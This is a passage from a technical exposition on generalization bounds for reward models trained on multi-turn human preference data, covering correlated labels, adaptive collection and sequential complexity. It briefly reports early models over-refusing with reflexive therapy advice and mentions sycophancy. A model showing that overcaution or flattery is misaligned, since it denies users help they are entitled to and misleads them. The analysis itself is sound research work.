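Suppose every comparison offers a concise reply and a detailed one. Half the users choose the concise reply with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. Each user's choices are independent once we know which half the user belongs to. Across all users the probability is 0.5, so a reward function that ignores the user and the earlier turns gives both replies the same score. But for each user, the true rewards differ by $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, in favor of the concise reply for the first half and the detailed reply for the second.

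Now suppose that a user chooses the concise reply at the first turn. By Bayes' rule there is an 80% chance that this user belongs to the half that likes concise replies, so the probability of a second concise choice is

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

After a user makes one concise choice, the second label has an expected error of 0.18 relative to the pooled probability of 0.5. After two concise choices, the probability that the next choice is concise rises to 0.76. The covariance between two labels from one user equals the variance of the probability of a concise choice across users, $0.3^2=0.09$. A single label has variance 0.25, so the correlation is $0.09/0.25=0.36$.

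This correlation does not fade with distance. It is 0.36 between turns 1 and 10, just as it is between turns 1 and 2. The fraction of concise choices in a conversation of $T$ turns therefore has variance

$$0.09+\frac{0.16}{T}.$$

Over ten turns, the standard deviation of the fraction is 0.33, compared with 0.16 for independent labels, and it never falls below 0.3 however long the conversation. Extra turns give a more precise estimate of this user's own rate, which is either 0.8 or 0.2, but only adding more users can bring the fraction closer to the population's 0.5.

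Memory can produce the same correlation between neighbouring turns. Users with no fixed taste might choose at random at first and then repeat their previous choice with probability 0.68. Their first two labels have the same joint distribution as before, but the correlation falls to 0.13 for labels two turns apart and 0.05 for labels three turns apart. Over ten turns the standard deviation of the fraction is 0.22, and the fraction approaches 0.5 as the conversation gets longer. An analyst who looked only at neighbouring turns could not tell these users from people with fixed tastes. A developer needs more users if tastes are fixed, whereas longer conversations also help if users are repeating themselves.

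A reward model that takes the conversation as input can correct part of the problem. If the previous reply is concise, the user probably chose it over a detailed one, and a sufficiently flexible model can learn to predict 0.68. Within a single conversation with a new user, the noise around this better prediction is a martingale difference again. After deployment, however, the user doesn't choose between replies, so an earlier concise reply is no longer evidence of the user's taste. The learned pattern could then lead the deployed model to stay concise simply because it began that way.

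Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a bound for data with a shared source. They draw $m$ raters at random and then $k$ independent comparisons for each rater. For a single reward model fixed in advance, with a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, the gap between average loss and population loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

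$$\frac1{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gm\Big(\tfrac1k\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(\ell\mid h)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb E[\ell\mid h])\Big)}\right],\qquad g=\log\frac2\delta,$$

where $h$ is the rater. This is what Bernstein's inequality, a concentration bound that uses the variance, gives if each rater's average loss counts as one observation. Dividing by $k$ shrinks only the variation within raters. The variation between them remains however many labels each provides.

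In the example, the prediction that a user will always choose the concise reply is wrong 20% of the time for half of the users and 80% of the time for the rest. With 10,000 labels, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.014 if each label comes from a different rater, 0.029 if 1,000 raters give ten each, and 0.25 if 20 raters give 500 each. Collecting a hundred times as many labels from the same 20 raters would leave the bound at 0.25.

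Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of labels, their bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a newly drawn rater. In a multi-turn conversation where the user is also the rater, the same person makes every comparison. Their theorem also assumes that comparisons are independent given the rater, so it does not cover path dependence. They follow common practice in treating the comparisons as i.i.d. to derive the training loss, and drop that assumption only for the bounds.

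### How developers collect conversational preferences

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-documented case, a set of dialogues collected by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Crowdworkers wrote to a language model, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the one "with which to proceed". A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. When Anthropic looked for its most prolific workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic kept the best of them on throughout the research, so even conversations on unrelated topics often shared a rater.

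Collection went through three phases. The base dataset has 86,000 comparisons, 44,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 in which workers tried to provoke harmful responses. All used one fixed model. For the next 54,000, a preference model trained on the base dataset selected each response, usually from 16 candidates. The last 22,000 came from models that Anthropic retrained roughly once a week for about five weeks. Adaptive collection therefore affects only the second and third phases.

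The comparisons became harder as the models improved. Bai and colleagues tested their final preference model on held-out comparisons from each phase, and its accuracy was 74% for the base data, 70% for the second phase and 67% for the third. An average over all the data therefore mixes several distributions, in proportions that depend on how long each phase lasted. Developers have a good reason to accept this mixing. In a controlled experiment on helpfulness, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 base comparisons and another on the same number split equally among the three phases. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

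Path dependence also had a visible effect. Workers who wanted help chose the better response at each turn, so their conversations improved, while workers who were testing for harm chose the worse response, so their conversations deteriorated. Bai and colleagues report that, as a result, the models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like beyond the first turn. Early versions often gave the same exaggerated response, such as advice to seek therapy, to any remotely sensitive question. Even if the label noise had been a martingale difference, the problem would have remained, because the data lacked the contexts needed to train the models.

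Anthropic also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Whether a comparison entered the dataset therefore depended partly on the judgement itself, whereas the decision to continue a conversation comes before the next judgement. Suppose 73 of 100 workers prefer response A and 27 prefer B, but 20 of the first group and 17 of the second have only a weak preference. Dropping the weak preferences leaves 53 labels for A and 10 for B, which raises A's share from 73% to 84%. Noise around 84% can still average zero, but the reward difference that fits the labels grows from 1.0 to 1.7.

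According to Lambert, raters in real-world use normally judge only the final response of a conversation, not every turn. That leaves one comparison per conversation, so the dependence between turns disappears, though two conversations can still share a rater or come from a retrained model. Lambert also discusses whether the person who writes the prompts should judge the answers, since separating the roles might reduce sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them). But he considers multi-turn collection impractical unless one person does both, because the conversation has to continue in real time. When developers do label every turn, it is therefore hard to avoid having the prompts and the judgments come from the same person.

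Data is also commonly collected in stages. Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over six weeks, with developers hoping that the data will visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. He notes that Meta collected the data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* uses a sliding window to build 65,606 preference pairs from conversations between a student and a tutor, with both sides written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The method takes the tutor's next reply as the preferred response and the tutor's following reply as the rejected one, then moves forward one exchange and repeats. This creates another link between comparisons, because the reply rejected in one pair is preferred in the next. If the features of successive replies were independent and did not depend on the context, the feature differences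 of neighbouring pairs would have a correlation of −0.5.

The labels of these pairs are fixed once the conversation exists, because the earlier reply is always marked as preferred. A theory of noisy human choice therefore barely applies to them. The paper presents the method as a heuristic for short, factual dialogues in which the most direct answer usually comes first. Its experiments use human or model ratings for two of the other three datasets.

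### Autocorrelation in recorded conversations

*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of dependence between turns. Schessl analysed 202 conversations between five German-speaking users and four AI systems (ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini). The conversations contain 11,639 turn pairs, each a user's message with the system's reply. The number of pairs per conversation ranges from 11 to 507, with a median of about 36. For each pair, he calculated 66 metrics of the text, such as how much its meaning had changed since the previous turn.

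Schessl then measured the autocorrelation of each metric, the correlation between its values at neighbouring turns. The averages for different types of metric range from 0.057 for the change in meaning between consecutive turns to 0.928 for running totals, which include earlier values by construction. He used a standard formula from climate science to estimate that 11,639 observations of a running total are equivalent to about 435 independent ones.

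His main result concerns associations between these metrics and labels that mark features such as manipulative replies. When he treated all turns as independent, 81 associations were statistically significant, even after he corrected for testing many at once. He then applied two stricter tests, one based on the reduced sample size and one that resampled whole conversations. Only 47 associations passed both, so 34 (42%) lost significance.

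Schessl also set aside 50 conversations to check whether the stricter tests identified more reliable findings. Of the 44 associations that passed the stricter tests in the other 152 conversations, 25 (57%) appeared again in the 50, compared with 9 of the 30 (30%) that passed only the ordinary test. This supports the stricter tests, although associations with smaller p-values would be more likely to recur under almost any method.

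The loss of associations does not closely follow autocorrelation. For the label that marks manipulative replies, all three associations with rolling averages survived despite an autocorrelation of 0.91, while both associations with a compression-based metric failed at an autocorrelation of only 0.11. Many categories have just two or three associations, so chance could explain much of this pattern.

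Schessl's formula for the reduced sample size is mistaken because it uses only the autocorrelation of the metric. The ordinary test produces too many false positives when both the metric and the labels are autocorrelated. If the labels are independent coin tosses, their noise has mean zero whatever the metric does, so the test gives about 5% false positives, as intended, and not the 70% or so that Schessl claims. If both autocorrelations decay geometrically, the effective sample size depends on their product. With autocorrelations of 0.928 for the metric and 0.5 for the labels, 11,639 observations would be equivalent to about 4,260 independent ones, not the 435 his formula gives. Some of the 34 associations may therefore have failed because one of the tests was too strict.

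This also limits what the study implies for preference learning. Path dependence makes the text of neighbouring turns similar, but that does not by itself make their label noise correlated. Features shared by both responses also cancel out, because a reward model learns from the difference between two responses to the same context. A preference dataset could therefore have highly autocorrelated text and almost uncorrelated label noise.

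The sample is also narrow, with only five users. Resampling whole conversations assumes that conversations by the same user are independent, which is doubtful with so few users. A language model supplied the labels. A linguist reviewed some of them, but Schessl, who worked alone, did not carry out a full reliability study. He presents 42% as a figure for his own corpus only. His survey still suggests that the problem is widespread, since 26 of about 30 papers with turn-level statistics made no correction for dependence.

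### Evidence from the labels themselves

There is much less data on preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Noise alone can explain this rate, even if the raters' wishes didn't change. If we ignore ties, which the study allowed, a rater who chooses one response with probability 0.8, independently on each occasion, makes the same choice twice $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time. Repeated judgements of one pair show how noisy the labels are, but not whether the noise at one turn predicts the noise at the next.

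*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is more relevant to fatigue. It compares three ways of recording preferences, with five annotators for each, and reports that quality declined less over long sessions with its own method than with binary choices. Groups this small cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. A decline in quality also need not make labels predict one another, because a tired rater may choose more randomly. The noise can then still be a martingale difference, but around probabilities closer to one half.

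Other kinds of annotation offer indirect evidence. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were. One of them noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower scores than they otherwise might have. The scores would then depend partly on the preceding texts, and neighbouring scores would differ more than the texts do. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators' runs of identical labels grew longer as they worked through batches of tweets, and the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. The annotators could have started to repeat themselves, which would make neighbouring labels more alike, but longer runs would also appear if later batches contained more tweets of one kind. The paper finds no link between speed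 and quality.

*Cascading Biases* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that fatigue has a large effect. It examines shortcuts that annotators take when they write questions about a passage, such as working unusually fast or copying text. The correlations between these shortcuts and the number of examples an annotator had already completed ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. If annotators had grown steadily more careless, the correlations would have been more strongly positive. However, a correlation over all of an annotator's work could miss a lapse of only a few turns.

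## Which steps of the proof fail, and the sequential complexity that replaces them

Now suppose the 10,000 comparisons come from 1,000 conversations of ten turns each. The turns don't share one fixed distribution, so there is no single population loss to estimate, and we use the conditional risk $\bar L_N(r)$ instead. We number the comparisons in the order raters made them and let $H_j$ be the history through comparison $j-1$. We want to show that $\bar L_N(\hat r)$ is close to $\bar L_N(r^*)$.

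### How far each step survives

Most of step 1 still holds. The split into three brackets is only algebra, and the middle bracket is still at most zero. For the last bracket, the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's bound to martingale differences with the same constants, so the margin is still 0.027 for one fixed function and 0.046 for a list of a thousand. These margins hold under all four kinds of dependence because the conditional risk already accounts for the history.

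Some kinds of dependence change which function has the lowest conditional risk. As long as the label noise is a martingale difference, no function has a lower conditional risk than the true reward. If users have different tastes that the reward ignores, or if labels depend on earlier labels, another function may have a lower risk, and training then moves towards that function as labels are added.

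Step 2 fails under every kind of dependence, because it exchanges single comparisons with imaginary ones as if nothing else would change.

Step 3 still works if the cover measures the distance between two functions by their largest difference at any input. Such a cover is a fixed list of functions that doesn't depend on the sample, so the proof can apply Azuma-Hoeffding to each function on the list and take a union bound. For linear rewards, this single-cover argument gives a gap of 0.32 for conversations, the same as for separate prompts. Dudley's integral gives better rates, but it relies on the random signs from step 2.

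Step 4 fails because McDiarmid's inequality requires that one comparison can change while the others stay fixed. Replacing the first turn of a conversation can change the nine turns after it, and under adaptive collection it can change later conversations too. Talagrand's inequality also requires independence, so the localization in step 5 fails as well.

### Why a turn cannot change places with its twin

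The two coins from the first section show why step 2 fails. Two heads in a row have probability $0.5\times0.8=0.4$, because the 80% coin is tossed after the fair coin lands heads. If we replace the first toss with an independent twin, another toss of the fair coin, and keep the second toss, the probability of two heads falls to $0.5\times0.65=0.325$, because the second toss lands heads with probability 0.65 overall and is independent of the twin. The exchange changes the distribution of the data, but the proof can insert a random sign only if the exchange leaves that distribution unchanged.

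In a conversation, a turn's twin may not fit the other turns. The text at turn 4 continues from the reply that the rater chose at turn 3, so if the rater chooses the other reply in turn 3's twin, turn 4 continues from a reply that the rater rejected. A shared topic causes the same problem, because the first turn's twin might be about tax law while the other nine turns are still about cooking. Under adaptive collection, the twin's label would have trained a different model. If labels depend on earlier labels, the twin's label would have led to different later ones.

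One way to avoid the problem is to assume mixing, meaning that distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent. Several researchers have proved uniform convergence under mixing, using complexity measures similar to those for independent data. But a ten-turn dialogue gives dependence little time to fade, and the dependence created by a user's fixed tastes never fades.

### A simple class that fits random choices perfectly

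Here the proof fails, and its conclusion can also be false, even when the class of models is very simple and the labels are unbiased.

In this example, an assistant lets users adjust the length of its answers. The current length $x$ ranges from 0 (shortest) to 1 (longest). At each turn the user compares a shorter version with a longer one, and the label is 1 if the user picks the shorter. The assistant starts at $x=\tfrac12$ and searches by bisection. After each choice, it keeps the part of the remaining range on the chosen side of $x$ and moves to the midpoint of that part. If a user picks shorter, then longer, then longer again, the lengths are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375.

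These users do not care about length, and each label is a fair coin toss. The developer considers the correct model, which always predicts 0.5, and a family of models in which users have an ideal length $\theta$. The model with threshold $\theta$ predicts that a user picks the shorter version with probability 0.7 when $x$ is above $\theta$ and 0.3 when $x$ is below it.

After the three choices above, any threshold between 0.375 and 0.5 fits all of them. The user asked for something shorter at 0.5, which is above such a threshold, and for something longer at 0.25 and 0.375, which are below it. The same happens for any sequence of choices. Each label halves the range of thresholds that fit, but the range never becomes empty, and the next length always falls in its middle. So at every sample size there is a threshold that fits every label. It gives probability 0.7 to each observed choice, where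 the correct model gives 0.5, and its advantage in log-likelihood per label is

$$\log0.7-\log0.5=\log1.4=0.336.$$

Maximum likelihood therefore always picks a wrong model, and its likelihood advantage over the true model grows with more data. After 10 labels, the data are 29 times as probable under the best threshold as under the true model, and after 100 labels about $4\times10^{14}$ times.

The selected model has an average loss of 0.36. Since the labels are fair coin flips, its conditional risk is the average of $-\log0.7$ and $-\log0.3$, or 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The gap between its average loss and its conditional risk is 0.42, however long the conversation lasts. The label noise is a martingale difference throughout, so path dependence alone causes the failure.

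The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points on which its members can produce every pattern of yes and no. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold cannot have the shorter of two lengths above it and the longer one below it. On 10,000 fixed lengths, thresholds produce only 10,001 patterns. If the lengths had been independent of the labels, a union bound over these patterns would have limited the expected gap to 0.018, which is too small for a threshold to beat the truth.

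The example adapts one from Rakhlin and Sridharan's *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*. In their version, fair coin flips determine successive bisections of the unit interval, and the functions are thresholds. The expected value of the largest gap between average and conditional expectation is one half at every sample size.

### Inserting the signs from the last turn backwards

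Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2013), in *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers*, found a version of step 2 that works for any kind of dependence. They also give each comparison a twin, but the twin depends on the history. At each turn they draw $w'_j$ from the same conditional distribution as $w_j$, independently of it. The expected loss of the twin, given the history, is the conditional expectation at that turn, which gives

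$$\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\big(\bar L_N(r)-\hat L_N(r)\big)\le\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\ell_r(w'_j)-\ell_r(w_j)\big).$$

We can swap the last comparison with its twin because nothing comes after it. This puts a random sign $s_N$ in front of the last term. Rakhlin and colleagues then replace the last pair with the pair that makes the expected value largest. This can only raise the bound, and the last pair no longer follows a distribution that an earlier swap could change. We can therefore also swap comparison $N-1$ with its twin, which gives its term a random sign, and repeat the argument back to the first turn.

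The worst pair at each turn can depend on the signs of the turns before it, so describing ten turns takes a binary tree of data points instead of ten fixed ones. The first data point is at the root, and the tree branches left or right according to each sign. In the bisection example, the root is the length $\tfrac12$, the next level has $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, and the level below that has four lengths. A tree of ten levels has 1,023 nodes, and each conversation follows a single path through them.

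Write $\mathbf w_j(s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})$ for the data point that a tree $\mathbf w$ has at level $j$ after the signs $s_1,\dots,s_{j-1}$. The sequential Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal G$ is

$$\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_N(\mathcal G)=\sup_{\mathbf w}\;\mathbb E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j\,g\big(\mathbf w_j(s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})\big),$$

and the new symmetrization inequality is

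$$\mathbb E\sup_{r\in\mathcal F}\big(\bar L_N(r)-\hat L_N(r)\big)\le2\,\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_N(\ell\circ\mathcal F).$$

The factor of 2 is the same as for independent data. If each level of a tree has the same data point at every node, the signs no longer affect which points appear, and the definition reduces to the classical one. Rakhlin and colleagues also prove that, for some way of generating the data, the expected gap is at least half the sequential complexity, apart from a correction of order $1/\sqrt N$. So no other measure of the class could improve the worst-case bound by much more than a constant factor.

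For linear rewards, the tree makes almost no difference. Let $\mathbf v_j$ be the difference between the two responses' features at level $j$. If the weights have length at most $a$, the ones that fit the signs best achieve $a$ times the length of $\frac1N\sum_js_j\mathbf v_j$. Squaring this length gives a sum of squares and cross terms such as $s_is_j\,\mathbf v_i^\top\mathbf v_j$ with $i<j$. Once the signs before $s_j$ are known, everything in the cross term except $s_j$ is fixed, and $s_j$ averages zero. Only the squares remain:

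$$\mathbb E\Big\|\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j\mathbf v_j\Big\|^2=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb E\|\mathbf v_j\|^2.$$

With the scaling from step 2 of the standard proof, $a=1$ and the squared length of a feature difference is 50. If this squared length is at most 50 at every node, not just on average, the complexity in the running example is again at most $\sqrt{50/10{,}000}$, or about 0.07. According to Rakhlin and Sridharan, many other classes also keep their rates from the independent case.

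Getting from rewards to losses takes more care. For independent data, the contraction inequality does this with a factor of 1. The sequential version that Rakhlin and colleagues prove has a factor of

$$8\big(1+4\sqrt2\,\log^{3/2}(eN^2)\big),$$

which is about 3,900 when $N$ is 10,000. A bound of this size has no practical use. Block, Dagan and Rakhlin (2021), in *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning*, later proved a contraction inequality without the logarithmic factor. Another option is to work with covers of the rewards, since a cover of the reward differences is automatically a cover of the losses at the same radius.

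### Covers and dimensions on a tree

For binary functions and independent data, it is enough to count the patterns that the class produces on the sample. Counting patterns on a whole tree would give far too large a number. For example, suppose a tree has ten levels and 512 leaves, all holding different data points, and the class has 512 functions, each equal to 1 at its own leaf and 0 everywhere else. These functions produce 512 patterns on the whole tree but only two along any single path, because each function is either 0 along the entire path or 1 only at the leaf.

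Rakhlin and colleagues therefore let the approximation depend on the path. A sequential cover of radius $\alpha$ is a set $V$ of trees with a number at each node, such that

$$\text{for every }g\in\mathcal G\text{ and every path }s\text{ there is a }\mathbf u\in V\text{ with }\;\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big|\mathbf u_j(s)-g(\mathbf w_j(s))\big|^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\alpha.$$

One function may be close to different members of the cover on different paths. In the example with 512 functions, two trees form a cover of radius zero. One has 0 at every node, and the other has 1 at the leaves and 0 elsewhere. The union bound also works for a finite set of trees:

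$$\mathbb E\max_{\mathbf u\in V}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j\mathbf u_j(s)\le\sqrt{2\log|V|\;\max_{\mathbf u\in V}\max_s\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf u_j(s)^2}.$$

Because this inequality holds at each radius, Dudley's integral bound still holds with the same constants, 4 and 12. Any cover in the sup norm (the largest difference over all inputs) also gives a sequential cover of the same size, so the entropy bound for linear rewards does not change.

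The sequential counterpart of the VC dimension is the Littlestone dimension, which is the greatest depth of a tree that the class shatters. A class shatters a tree if, for every path, some function in the class matches the sign at every node along it. Nick Littlestone introduced the dimension in 1988 to study prediction one step at a time. If some function in the class is always right, the dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force the best learner to make. Thresholds on a continuous scale shatter the bisection tree at every depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite although their VC dimension is 1.

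If lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 words, the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is only 10, because ten halvings reduce the range to a single length. A binary class with Littlestone dimension $d$ has a sequential cover of radius zero with at most $(eN/d)^d$ trees when $N>d$. The logarithm of this number grows like $d\log N$, so the complexity goes to zero as $N$ grows. The same formula with the VC dimension in place of $d$ bounds the number of patterns for independent data.

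Reward functions take real values, so they need a version of shattering with a scale. A class shatters a tree at scale $\alpha$ if each node can be assigned a reference value so that, for every path, some function in the class is at least $\alpha/2$ above the reference value where the sign is positive and at least $\alpha/2$ below it where the sign is negative. The sequential fat-shattering dimension, $\text{fat}_\alpha$, is the greatest depth of a tree that the class shatters at scale $\alpha$.

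This version shows how much depends on the sharp jump in the threshold models. If each function instead rises steadily from −1 to 1 along a ramp covering a tenth of the length scale, two functions can differ by 0.5 at some length only when their ramps are at least 0.025 apart. At most 41 ramps fit on the scale at that spacing, and shattering a tree of depth $d$ takes $2^d$ of them, so $\text{fat}_{0.5}$ is at most 5. Making the ramp ten times steeper raises this limit only to 8.

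In the bisection example, all remaining lengths after four halvings lie within the ramp of the best-fitting model, where its predicted probabilities get closer and closer to 0.5. Its advantage per label then shrinks by about half at each turn, so the total advantage stays bounded and the average goes to zero. Rakhlin and Sridharan attribute the difficulty of thresholds to the infinite precision with which data points can be chosen, combined with the little information in a yes-or-no answer. They recommend ramps as a convenient remedy.

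### Many short conversations restore convergence

In the bisection example, the failure also requires one conversation to continue forever. Suppose $n$ users each have a separate conversation of $T$ turns, all starting at $x=\tfrac12$. The only lengths that can occur are the $2^T-1$ nodes of the tree, which divide the scale into $2^T$ cells. Thresholds in the same cell make the same predictions, so there are only $2^T$ different threshold models.

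To measure how well a threshold fits, count $+1$ for each label that it fits and $-1$ for each label that it doesn't, and take the average over all $nT$ labels. For any fixed threshold, this average has mean zero because the labels are fair coins. The union bound over trees then gives

$$\mathbb E\max_\theta\big(\text{average for }\theta\big)\le\frac{\sqrt{2\log(2^T)\cdot nT}}{nT}=\sqrt{\frac{2\log2}{n}}.$$

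This is 0.037 for 1,000 conversations, compared with exactly 1 for a single conversation of any length. Multiplying 0.037 by 0.42 gives a gap in the loss of 0.016. This is an upper bound, and the true deviation may be considerably smaller, because the calculation treats all $2^T$ models as unrelated even though most neighbouring thresholds disagree on very few conversations.

The example also shows how soon maximum likelihood recovers. A threshold model beats the truth only if it fits more than 60.3% of the labels, which corresponds to an average above 0.206. For ten-turn conversations, Azuma-Hoeffding and a union bound over the 1,024 models limit the probability of this to

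$$1{,}024\,\exp\!\big(-10n\times0.206^2/2\big).$$

With 47 conversations the limit is already below 5%, so maximum likelihood almost always picks the correct model in the running example.

These conversations help because each one restarts from the middle. Adaptive collection could undo this. If the developer changed the default length after every conversation to the length that the last user reached, 1,000 conversations would amount to one bisection of 10,000 turns. But the bisection would have to stop once two lengths could no longer be told apart. If the assistant stores lengths with 53 binary digits, about the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, there are at most $2^{53}$ distinguishable cells, and the union bound for 10,000 labels is 0.09. The bound depends on the number of distinguishable contexts only through its logarithm, although conversations can differ in far more ways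 than length.

### The uniform martingale law of large numbers

A law of large numbers guarantees that averages approach expected values as data accumulates. A class $\mathcal G$ satisfies the uniform martingale law if this happens for all its members at once, with conditional expectations as the target, and at a speed that doesn't depend on how the data came about. Formally, for every $\delta>0$,

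$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\sup_P\,P\Big(\sup_{N\ge m}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big|\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(\mathbb E[g(w_j)\mid H_j]-g(w_j)\big)\Big|>\delta\Big)=0.$$

The supremum over $P$ includes every possible user, rater and retraining schedule. For functions with values between −1 and 1, Rakhlin and colleagues prove that the following three statements are equivalent:

- $\mathcal G$ satisfies the uniform martingale law.
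- $\text{fat}_\alpha(\mathcal G)$ is finite for every $\alpha>0$.
- $\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_N(\mathcal G)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows.

Thresholds on a continuous scale fail all three conditions. Linear rewards with bounded weights and features satisfy them, and so do smooth reward functions on a bounded set of inputs, because these functions have finite covers in the largest-difference distance.

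The law does not give a useful error margin for a dataset of ordinary size. In the course of the proof, Rakhlin and colleagues bound the probability of a gap larger than $\alpha$ by

$$8\Big(\frac{16eN}{\alpha}\Big)^{\text{fat}_{\alpha/8}}e^{-N\alpha^2/128}.$$

If the dimension in the exponent is 10 and $N$ is 10,000, the formula excludes only gaps above about 1.3 at 95% confidence, where the largest possible gap is 2. Block and colleagues removed unnecessary powers of $\log N$ from bounds of this kind. In their version, the term that depends on the confidence level $1-\rho$ is a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\rho)/N}$, the same form that McDiarmid's inequality gives for independent data. They do not give a value for the constant.

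For linear rewards there is a sharper replacement for step 4, with explicit constants. In maximum likelihood, the random error at each turn is the label noise multiplied by the feature difference $v_j$. Call this vector $e_j$ and scale the features so that it has length at most 1. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities*, bound the sum of such vectors by means of an imaginary forecaster. Before each turn, the forecaster uses the earlier vectors to choose a vector $\hat y_j$ of length at most 1, by gradient descent. For any sequence at all, the choices satisfy

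$$\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^{N}e_j\Big\|\le\sqrt N+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j^\top e_j.$$

The forecaster chooses $\hat y_j$ before the label arrives, so each term of the last sum is a martingale difference, and Azuma-Hoeffding applies to the sum. The length of the total error therefore exceeds $\sqrt N+u$ with probability at most $e^{-u^2/(2N)}$. For 10,000 comparisons, the average error vector has length at most 0.034 with 95% probability, whether or not the comparisons are independent.

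Sequential complexity comes from forecasting problems of this kind. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) studies a game in which a learner makes a prediction, an opponent reveals the outcome, and the learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed function in hindsight. For predictions with absolute loss, the smallest average regret that a learner can guarantee is between one and two times the sequential Rademacher complexity. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Binary Alphabets and Large Classes of Experts* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2015) proves upper and lower bounds in terms of sequential complexities for the logarithmic loss, the loss that reward models use. In the bisection example, no forecaster can expect a loss below 0.69 on a fair coin, but the best threshold in hindsight has a loss of 0.36. The regret is therefore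 at least 0.336 per label, which is the same gap that led maximum likelihood to the wrong answer.

A developer who can label only some turns faces a slightly different problem, because the labeled sample has to represent the whole stream. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) studies random subsamples of a stream whose items an opponent chooses adaptively. *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) extends such laws of large numbers to several independent opponents.

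### Would real users ever reach the worst case?

Sequential complexity may be too pessimistic for preference data, because it is computed on the worst of all possible trees and users do not try to mislead the learner. Users do ask for shorter or longer answers, which can resemble a bisection on length, but an assistant rarely hits a requested length exactly, and few conversations continue this way for more than a few turns.

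Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, define a version of the complexity for the distribution $P$ that actually produces the data. They draw each data point and its twin from the true conditional distribution, but the history behind that distribution follows the random signs. When the sign of an earlier turn selects the original, the imaginary conversation continues from the original, and when it selects the twin, the conversation continues from the twin. In the coin example, suppose the first toss is heads and its twin is tails. If the sign selects the twin, the second toss and its twin both use the fair coin, as they should after tails. Each exchange now changes the later turns in the right way, so the signs can go in without a worst case. The result is

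$$\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G,P)=\mathbb E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j\,g\big(\mathbf w_j(s)\big),$$

where the expected value is over random trees drawn in this way as well as over the signs. Twice this quantity bounds the expected gap between conditional risk and empirical loss. For independent data from one distribution it equals the classical Rademacher complexity, and it never exceeds the worst-case sequential complexity.

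The distribution-dependent complexity cannot help when the data really does come from a bisection. It has to be at least 0.21, because the gap in the single long conversation is 0.42 at every sample size. But a little randomness in the lengths makes a large difference. Rakhlin and colleagues study half-spaces, which are thresholds in several dimensions and also have infinite Littlestone dimension. They show that adding even exponentially small noise to the opponent's choices makes the class learnable. If an assistant's answers miss the target length by up to 5% of the scale, halving the range more than about four times would have little effect on the lengths users see.

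They also find that if the contexts are independent draws from one distribution, the class is no harder to learn in their prediction game than with fully independent data, even if an opponent chooses the labels. For preference data, this suggests that path dependence and adaptive collection can make sequential complexity larger than classical complexity because they affect the contexts. A tired rater who judges separate prompts would not make it larger, though the labels could still be biased.

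The distribution-dependent version is hard to calculate because it requires knowing how the next turn depends on every possible history, including histories that mix real turns with twins. A developer who has the model can sample the assistant's replies after any such history. But users' replies and raters' choices would have to come from new experiments or from a simulation of people, and errors in the simulation would carry over to the bound.

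## Counting conversations instead of turns

The standard proof swaps each comparison with an independent copy, which doesn't work for single turns but can work for whole conversations. If one fixed model collects the 1,000 conversations in the running example, and no user, rater or topic appears in more than one of them, the conversations are independent draws from one distribution. Every step of the proof then holds with conversations in place of comparisons.

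### One conversation as one observation

Let $W_i$ stand for all the comparisons in conversation $i$, and let its loss be the average over its turns:

$$\bar\ell_r(W_i)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_r(w_{i,t}).$$

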